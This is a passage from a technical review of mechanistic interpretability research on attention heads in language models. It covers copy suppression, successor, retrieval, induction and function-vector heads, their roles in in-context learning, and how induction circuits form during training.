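In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attribute one main role to head 10.7 of GPT-2 small across all kinds of text. Take the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" because that word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the names task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though "Mary" is correct. When researchers remove the name movers, there is less to suppress, and head 10.7 and the other main negative head, 11.10, together account for 39% of the self-repair that follows.

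The weights support both halves of this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it. In real text, the figure was 78% for tokens that got more than 10% of the head's attention. On the QK side, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding direction as the query, as if the model were about to predict that token. The best-matching key was the token's own in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one. This is evidence against the head matching every token with itself, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

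To estimate how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, they reduced the head to the mechanism alone. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model rated most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with an average. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

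where $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and those with the reduced head. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same quantity when an average replaces the head's entire direct contribution to the logits. The result was 76.9%, but other reasonable tests give very different figures.

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Reduced head, divergence from the full model | 76.9% |
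| Reduced head, average change in loss | 82% |
| Reduced head, average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention computed only from the direction of each predicted token | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a fitted adjustment for each token | 61% |

Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% probably arises because the 76.9% is based on divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. A reduced head that kept half of every change would leave a quarter of the divergence and score 75%. On a scale proportional to the change in the logits, 76.9% corresponds to $1 - \sqrt{0.231}$, or about 52%.

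The last two tests check attention more strictly. The reduced head keeps the real attention weights for the tokens it attends to, so the first three figures don't test whether the account predicts how strongly the head attends. When the weights come from the predicted tokens alone, three quarters of the effect is lost, even with the OV circuit intact. The head also responds to something in its query that McDougall and colleagues could not identify.

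Some of the shortfall arises because the head also suppresses related forms of the word it attends to. After attending to "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" most. However, parts of the same procedure also explain over 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 still scores highest, but its 76.9% should be compared with those scores as well as with zero.

### Successor heads

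Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, tested the OV circuits of many models on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, attending to a token raised the logit of its successor more than that of any other member of the sequence. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

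The heads rely partly on features for the last digit of a number. Gould and colleagues found ten such features using a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "second" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head predict "eighth". Counting only changes to a larger digit, this arithmetic worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Changes to a smaller digit usually failed because the head is biased towards larger numbers in general, which the features don't explain. The arithmetic also doesn't work for days or letters.

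To see what a successor head does on ordinary text, the researchers took 128 passages of 512 tokens and replaced the direct output of head 12.0, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, with its average. They then categorized the predictions that got worse. A prediction counted as succession if the correct token was the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attended most. These cases accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss. The rest came from acronyms (attending to "Defense" before "OSD"), copying, numbers that were larger than an earlier one but not the next in order, and predictions that fitted none of these categories (28.7%).

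Succession's share was 33% when the head's output was replaced with its output on another text instead of the average. When later layers could also respond to the change, the share was 27% or 30%, depending on the replacement. All these figures leave out the predictions that the head made worse. They can't be compared with the 76.9% for copy suppression, because Gould and colleagues sorted whole predictions by the correct answer, whereas McDougall and colleagues tested how well a reduced head could replace the real one.

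Gould and colleagues also tested the reverse, using 64 prompts from real text where the correct answer is the next number or letter in a list. On all 64, head 12.0 contributed more to the correct logit than any other head. They take this as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists, but other heads may be able to replace it even though it contributes the most.

### Retrieval heads

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used about 600 such tests per model to find the heads that fetch the answer. As the model writes each token of the hidden sentence, a head gets credit if its highest attention is on that token in the text. A head that does this for nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Depending on the model, 45%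 to 73% of heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head.

Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's score on the test to below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads masked, the models recalled part of the sentence, and with more masked they made up fluent but false answers. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, masking reduced the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Masking hardly affected direct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, but it clearly harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question.

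The retrieval score has two weaknesses as a definition. It uses only attention, so it doesn't measure what the head writes. It also doesn't distinguish retrieval from induction. Once the model has written the first token of the hidden sentence, an induction head attends to the token that follows that one in the text, which raises its retrieval score.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured attention from the question instead. If $q$ is the set of positions in the question and $D$ the positions in the relevant passages, a head's score is

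$$\frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D} A_{ij}$$

averaged over, in one case, 70 realistic questions about long texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 highest-scoring heads shared only eight with the 32 that Wu and colleagues' method selects. Masking the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the original set did much less harm, even though the needle test had been used to choose it.

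The original heads may still be valid, because the two scores may find heads involved in different stages of the same process. The original score measures attention while the model writes the answer, and the question-based score measures it while the model reads the question. Both were still in use in 2026, when *From Interpretability to Performance* started from the original score and *DySCO* from the question-based one.

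Random heads are also a weak control, because heads in some layers matter more than heads in others for almost every task. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) compares retrieval heads in Qwen and Gemma models with the same number of other heads from the same layers, and selects and tests the heads on separate inputs. Zeroing the retrieval heads still impaired the models' ability to name the next relevant item in their reasoning more than zeroing the other heads did. The share of heads that do retrieval probably varies between models, though. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), models with fewer but wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as models of the same size with more heads, and they retrieved better.

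### Sorting attention patterns automatically

Nobody can read examples for every head of a large model. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches of the patterns, then used its internal representations to group each head's patterns. The patterns came from three StarCoder2 code-writing models run on about 110,000 inputs, nearly all of them Java files. The largest model produced 211 million patterns.

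Some groups showed familiar patterns, such as the diagonal stripes of induction, while others had square structures that the researchers had not seen described before. These squares did not appear when they gave the models random tokens. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few groups of patterns. Many heads in the 7-billion-parameter model had more, especially in later layers, but fewer heads did in the 15-billion-parameter model. Different patterns don't necessarily mean different roles, since the same rule can produce different patterns on different texts.

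Katzy and colleagues then used the groups to predict whether the model's next token would be correct. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, where chance is 50%. They also zeroed the heads that mattered most to this classifier. When the model was predicting the end of a line, zeroing a few of these heads raised the number of correct predictions by up to 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. Half of the 2,000 predictions were wrong by design, so the gain on ordinary code could be quite different. Zeroing hundreds of these heads made every prediction wrong.

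Oddly, accuracy rose both when the researchers removed heads whose patterns were associated with correct predictions and when they removed those associated with errors. So a head's importance to the classifier doesn't show whether it helps the model. Because the method doesn't reveal mechanisms, Katzy and colleagues present it as a low-compute way to find heads worth examining.

### Using head roles to design a model

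Ordinary attention compares every pair of positions, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes much less computation but loses exact details. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps full attention only in the heads that need it. It ranks all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B using activation patching and path patching. For retrieval, a head counted as critical if corrupting it removed at least 1% of the preference for the correct answer. Only 29 heads, scattered over many layers, met this standard, while 407 fell below 0.5%. Retrieval collapsed when only the top few heads were knocked out.

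They then used five methods to choose a quarter of the heads to keep, replaced the rest with linear attention, and briefly retrained each version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Heads that keep full attention | One needle, 16K–32K tokens | One needle, 64K–256K tokens | Hard reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
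| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Most important across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

Ranking heads across the whole model clearly helps, and that result is stronger evidence for the measured roles than ablation alone, because the other heads had a chance to adapt during retraining. But Tan and colleagues ranked the heads on the same five kinds of needle task that they used for evaluation, only with shorter texts. The retrieval scores therefore don't show how well the selection would work for other uses of long texts.

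The experiment also shows a limit of scoring heads one at a time. When only 56 heads had full attention, almost twice the number of critical heads, accuracy on the longer texts fell to 58.1%. When the researchers kept full attention in 56 heads but required at least one in every layer, accuracy was 81.0%. Some heads with low individual scores must therefore matter in combination, or because of their layer.

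### What a role description must predict

A description such as "copies relevant content" can fit almost any example after the fact. A description is testable only if someone can use it to predict, from the text alone, where the head will attend and which logits or features it will change. Luger and colleagues could not make these predictions for the answer-selection head. They note that with a precise description, a person or another model could check every example and flag those that don't fit.

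The check has to measure both how often the head does what the description predicts and how much of the head's activity the description covers. Head 12.0 contributed most on all 64 lists, but succession accounts for only about a third of its benefit on ordinary text. The rule about foreign cities held in 98% of the sentences written to test it, but nobody has measured how much of that head's attention the rule explains. The results for copy suppression show that any estimate of coverage also needs a comparison with heads that are supposed to have other roles.

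A full description also has to cover competition between tokens, including priority orders like those in the toy model with two signal tokens. Luger and colleagues would have missed such rules because they examined one pair of tokens at a time. Finally, it should include the cases where the behaviour stops. For example, "Attends from the second token of a year to the first" wrongly predicts strong attention in "1990".

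## What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of its input. This is the broadest claim about any type of attention head. Later experiments have supported the hypothesis under one measure of in-context learning and mostly gone against it under another.

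### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls over the course of a text. If $L_t$ is the average loss at the $t$-th token, then

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A value of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) introduced the name in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* to distinguish this quantity from few-shot accuracy, which is the share of correct answers when the prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples.

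A plain induction head does not help when the answer is absent from the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", but the head attends to "Athens" and "Beijing" because they follow earlier colons, and it raises the logits of these two wrong answers. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht et al., 2025) calls such tasks abstractive, and calls tasks whose answer appears in the prompt extractive.

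### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues offered six arguments that induction heads contribute to in-context learning: the timing of the change in training, a modified architecture, ablations, examples of abstract behaviour, the known mechanism, and the similarity between small and large models. They drew on 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, during which the training loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

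The predictions changed as one would expect if the models had just learned to copy. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing could still have another explanation. Models may learn in this window to compose heads across layers, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. The evidence is also coarser for the large models, which have 14 or 15 snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

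The final value of 0.4 is puzzling because it is about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, after which the loss falls by a similar amount in models of all sizes. Large models are far better at few-shot tasks, so a measure that is about the same for large and small models cannot be tracking that ability.

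### Moving the change and removing the heads

An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, which normally takes an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues built this into the architecture by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$. If $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.5$, half of the key at "B" in "A B" comes from "A", so a later "A" can match it directly. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing because it shows the effect of changing the keys. But smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, so they could also help heads that do something other than induction.

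The best evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads at various stages of training, all in the small models and none in the large ones. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads. In models with MLP layers, in-context learning can also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes the ablations harder to interpret.

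*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports how removing the strongest induction head from small open models affected their performance on a synthetic copying task. The effect stood out from that of removing 24 random heads in one OPT model and two Pythia models, but was weak or not significant in GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

### From literal copying to looser matching

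For large models, the argument that induction heads contribute to in-context learning depends on these heads doing more than copying. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that all pass the test on repeated random tokens. One copies text literally, and another attends to the corresponding next word when the model translates between English, French and German.

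The third head works on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From each colon, it gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, compared with 25% if its attention were spread evenly over four equally common types. These examples show that the same head can do both literal and abstract matching, but they don't show how much of either a model needs.

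Induction heads should help more later in a text because they work like a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar earlier case, and a longer context contains more cases. Matching more abstract features instead of exact tokens would extend the method to looser matches. The final argument is that small and large models go through the same change with similar measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same. Olsson and colleagues point out, however, that large models have many more heads and could form other kinds of composition at the same time.

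They graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the last cell, since there were no ablations of the large models and few snapshots of them. All of these grades concern the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy.

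### Heads that carry a description of the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that matter in few-shot tasks, using a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate task $t$, and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
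3. Insert $\bar{a}^t$ into the run on a shuffled prompt, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$.

$$\text{score} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; a := \bar{a}^t) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt, so a head can score well only if it carries information about the task in general. The heads with the highest scores across tasks are called function-vector heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the top ten. The sum is the function vector, which represents the task.

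They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, such as producing antonyms or capital cities, for questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
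| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector has little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it selects a procedure for later layers to carry out. It also works on prompts formatted differently from those it was extracted from. With the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

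Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text. Function vectors may not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they were effective mainly at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that attempts to induce tasks with them in Gemma 3 models have so far failed.

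### Comparing the two kinds of heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of the top 1% to 20% of heads of each kind with averages and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads.

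Part of that harm came from heads that score well on both measures. Although the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common in seven of the models and shared only 5% to 15% in the rest, the top function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, so removing the 100 strongest induction heads also removes many of the top function-vector heads.

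Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while protecting the top 2% of the other kind.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | Similar to random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large, with a lead that grows with model size | Smaller, though the gap narrows with model size |

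In the smallest model, the two kinds had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. So on this measure, evidence from small models, where the case for induction heads is strongest, does not apply to large models.

The overlap may explain an opposing result. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, and the models benefited little from examples on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think such studies credited induction heads with the effects of heads that also carry function vectors.

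The contribution of induction heads also depends on the type of task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* uses synthetic token sequences that a model can learn only from the context. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

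The comparison also favors function-vector heads. Researchers select them because their outputs raise the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, and then test them on few-shot prompts with different tasks. They select induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. It would have been surprising if induction heads had mattered more, so the more informative result is that they have almost no effect in the larger models.

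### What a difference in losses hides

Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated these ablations in October 2026 on three newly trained models based on a 3-billion-parameter design (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). One was an ordinary transformer, another grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third applied one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

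They also measured the increase in loss at each position with 9% of heads removed. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, after the first few tokens, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads raised the loss less at first, but the increase kept growing. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels any increase that is the same at both, as these invented numbers show.

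| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.65 | 2.40 | 0.25 |

Here the function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but the measure doesn't reflect their contribution. Something similar happened in the ordinary transformer, where function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even late in the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important. These two models also depended more on induction heads for few-shot tasks, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head varies with how a model is built as well as with its size.

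A higher token-loss difference doesn't always mean that a model has become better at using its context. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most heads other than induction heads raised the difference. They suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for the model to get right through in-context learning.

### Training models to copy less, or more

Ablating induction heads in a trained model cannot show whether the model needed them to acquire its other abilities. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, and conjectured that learning induction helps models develop function-vector heads. Şahin and colleagues tested a related idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model with the loss omitted on tokens that induction could predict, which were 31.7% of the training tokens.

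After 5,000 steps, the altered model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%. By the end of training, only one head in the altered model had ever attended strongly in the induction pattern, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary one. Yet the altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, nearly the same as the ordinary model's 20.6%, and it still developed function-vector heads.

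When none of the examples contained the right answer, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%. This doesn't necessarily mean that it learned tasks better. At the positions that counted in training, if the current token had occurred before, the token that followed it then was always wrong. Training therefore pushed the model to avoid copying, which helps when every answer in the examples is wrong. Six of the ten heads with the strongest induction attention pattern lowered the logit of the token an induction head would normally copy.

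In the same experiment, the ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped as usual, while the altered model's got worse during training. On texts where induction could not predict either of the two tokens compared, the ordinary model showed no jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues found seems to come from induction, but mostly because so much ordinary text repeats itself. The experiment weakened induction without eliminating it, and the main results come from one run per condition, so induction could still play a smaller role in development.

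Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to increase induction activity by mixing short sequences of repeated random tokens into the training text. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not clearly improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on the tasks from Todd and colleagues. That model also had more heads with positive induction scores, 12 compared with 6, so this comparison does not show that extra induction activity fails to help.

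Removing the strongest induction heads in each layer lowered the naturally trained models' scores on these tasks by 15% to 23%, more than removing random heads did. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so their result is open to the same objection as Crosbie and Shutova's.

### Heads that oppose or depend on each other

A group of heads can have no net effect even when its members have effects individually. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) selected heads in three Pythia models that respond to the labels in few-shot prompts, and divided them into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which oppose it. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

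Across six settings, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models were not good at these tasks, and the largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Still, the same cancellation could occur among induction heads. Even in the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, two of the top ten heads by attention lowered the logit of the token to be copied. So if ablating a group of heads does no more harm than ablating random heads, that is weaker evidence that the individual heads in the group don't contribute.

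Other results suggest a division of labour between heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies rules about the order of items, such as ABA, in Gemma 2-2B. When the prompt contained no examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. With nine later retrieval heads disabled at the final position, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to fetch the item from the prompt. For tasks like this, it is unclear which kind of head accounts for most of the performance, because removing either one destroys most of it.

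### What else improves with context

A longer text could also help in ways other than copying and task vectors. In September 2025, Anthropic published a preliminary note comparing the features active on English paragraphs with those active on their French translations. The overlap, measured as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either, was usually higher for the last sentences of a paragraph than for the first. For unrelated paragraphs, it tended to fall instead. The researchers think the model builds up a richer representation of meaning as it reads, which could lower the loss on later tokens without any literal repetition. The note doesn't identify the heads responsible or measure any effect on the loss, so it doesn't show how much this contributes.

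How much induction heads contribute also depends on what counts as an induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. Token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense, while concept heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

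Concept heads do something like the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind for large models, and Feucht and colleagues argue that they may matter more widely for in-context learning. But the usual test on random tokens can miss concept heads. Yin and Steinhardt relied on this test, so their ablations are evidence against literal induction as the main source of few-shot learning in large models, but leave the broader hypothesis largely untested.

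## Following heads through training

Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, and the loss drops as they do. The whole circuit may form at once, or its parts may develop slowly and lower the loss only when they work together. To tell which, researchers measure each part's progress at checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and see which part develops first. For a first-layer head, the measure might be its average attention to the previous token. A part can develop early without the others depending on it, so researchers then hold one part at its starting value, or supply it in finished form, and see how the rest learns.

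A poor progress measure can make learning look more abrupt than it is. For example, accuracy stays at zero while the right token climbs from rank 50,257 to rank 2. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that accuracy on repeated random tokens rose slightly later than the right token's average rank and the heads' attention to that token.

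### Why a product learns slowly and then fast

Suppose a circuit works only as well as the product of two parts with strengths $a$ and $b$, and training minimizes $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

Each part learns at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so when both are small, both learn slowly. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the product $p = ab$ follows

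$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(1-p)$$

This is an S-shaped curve. When three parts start out equal, each obeys $da/dt = a^2(1-a^3)$, and the curve stays nearly flat for much longer before rising. In the table, every part still to be learned starts at 0.01, and the others are already at 1.

| Parts left to learn | Time until the product reaches 10% | Time until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.3 |
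| Two | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Three | 98 | 100 |

The parts grow during the wait. With two parts, each has grown from 0.01 to 0.1 by time 2.3, while their product is still only 0.01. A progress measure for a single part would show this growth long before the loss does.

### Supplying parts one at a time

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, modeled the induction circuit as a product of three parts and then tested that model. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences with two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The transformer had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the transformer couldn't memorize them.

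At first, the model split its prediction equally between the two labels shown, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%, and the progress measure, a second-layer head's attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one, rose at the same time.

To see what caused the wait, the researchers clamped parts of the circuit, fixing the relevant activations at their ideal values throughout training. They used a version with only one active head in the second layer.

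| Supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Smooth exponential fall |

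The circuit therefore seems to have three parts that depend on each other during training: the first layer's record of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. Researchers often use attention to the previous token to measure progress, but supplying it alone hardly helped.

The three parts also explain how the data affect timing. More kinds of characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the jump, so the loss curve alone could not have distinguished them.

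Several second-layer heads became induction heads in the full model. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. Each of these heads could also learn the task when it was the only active head in its layer, but more slowly than the full set did. Extra heads can therefore speed up training even if the finished model barely depends on them.

### Learning from the output backwards

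Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied the order in which the parts form. They generated sequences of characters that mostly follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's works. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters. The same output character always follows a given trigger within a sequence, but that output changes from one sequence to the next. A model can therefore learn the ordinary pairs from its training data, but it has to find the triggers' outputs in the context. After an output's first occurrence, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted it correctly at least 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

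The researchers then simplified the model by leaving the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values. They treated each remaining matrix as an associative memory, a sum of stored pairs:

$$W = \sum_k v_k u_k^{\top}$$

If the input vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, as random high-dimensional vectors are, then $W u_k \approx v_k$. The progress measure is the share of pairs for which $W u_k$ matches the correct $v_k$ better than any other. In the first layer, for example, a stored pair links a position to the previous one.

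Bietti and colleagues froze matrices for the first 300 steps and found that the attention matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned to copy. The output matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the context, because the right output always occurs in the context after an earlier trigger, while other characters are no more common than usual. Once copying works, the model benefits from attending to the right place, so the second layer's matching improves next, and the first layer's attention to the previous token comes last. They also proved that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough.

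When everything trained together, the model learned the ordinary letter pairs faster than the induction circuit. The previous-token head also learned early positions in the sequence much sooner than late ones, probably because finding a trigger's first occurrence is enough.

### Memorized answers and answers from the context

In Bietti and colleagues' task, a model can get the outputs only from the context. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used a task that a model can solve either from memory or from the context. Each sequence shows eight items with their labels, followed by a target from the same class as at least one of the items. There are 32 labels, and each class normally keeps its label throughout training. Reddy measured memorization using targets whose class was not in the context, and in-context learning using classes the model had never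 seen. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that chooses the label.

More classes, more variation within each class, and more items of the same class in one sequence all improved in-context learning and reduced memorization. The exception was when class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, with the $k$-th most common class's frequency proportional to $1/k$. The model then memorized the common classes and used the context for the rest. Reddy explains the tradeoff between the two solutions as a race, in which whichever develops first removes most of the loss that would have trained the other.

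To study the jump, Reddy added sequences with new classes to the training data and tracked four progress measures. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which is right one time in eight instead of one in 32. The target's attention to labels in general also rose early. The first layer's attention to the previous token and the target's attention to the correct label appeared only at the jump. In a simplified model with a few parameters, the jump still occurred when Reddy prevented the target from attending more to labels in general, so the jump did not require that early change.

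Reddy describes the jump with a loss that has three nested parameters. Let $p$ be the first layer's preference for the previous token, $m$ the strength of the second layer's match, and $c$ how well the classifier recognizes labels. With $N$ pairs in the context and $L$ labels in total,

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,c, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p + N}$$

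All three parameters start at zero. Changing $m$ has no effect on the loss until $c$ is above zero, and changing $p$ has no effect until $m$ is above zero. The parameters must therefore develop in the order $c$, $m$, $p$, from the output backwards, as in Bietti and colleagues' experiments.

The formula also explains the slow phase. At the start, the gradient pushes $c$ upwards with strength

$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

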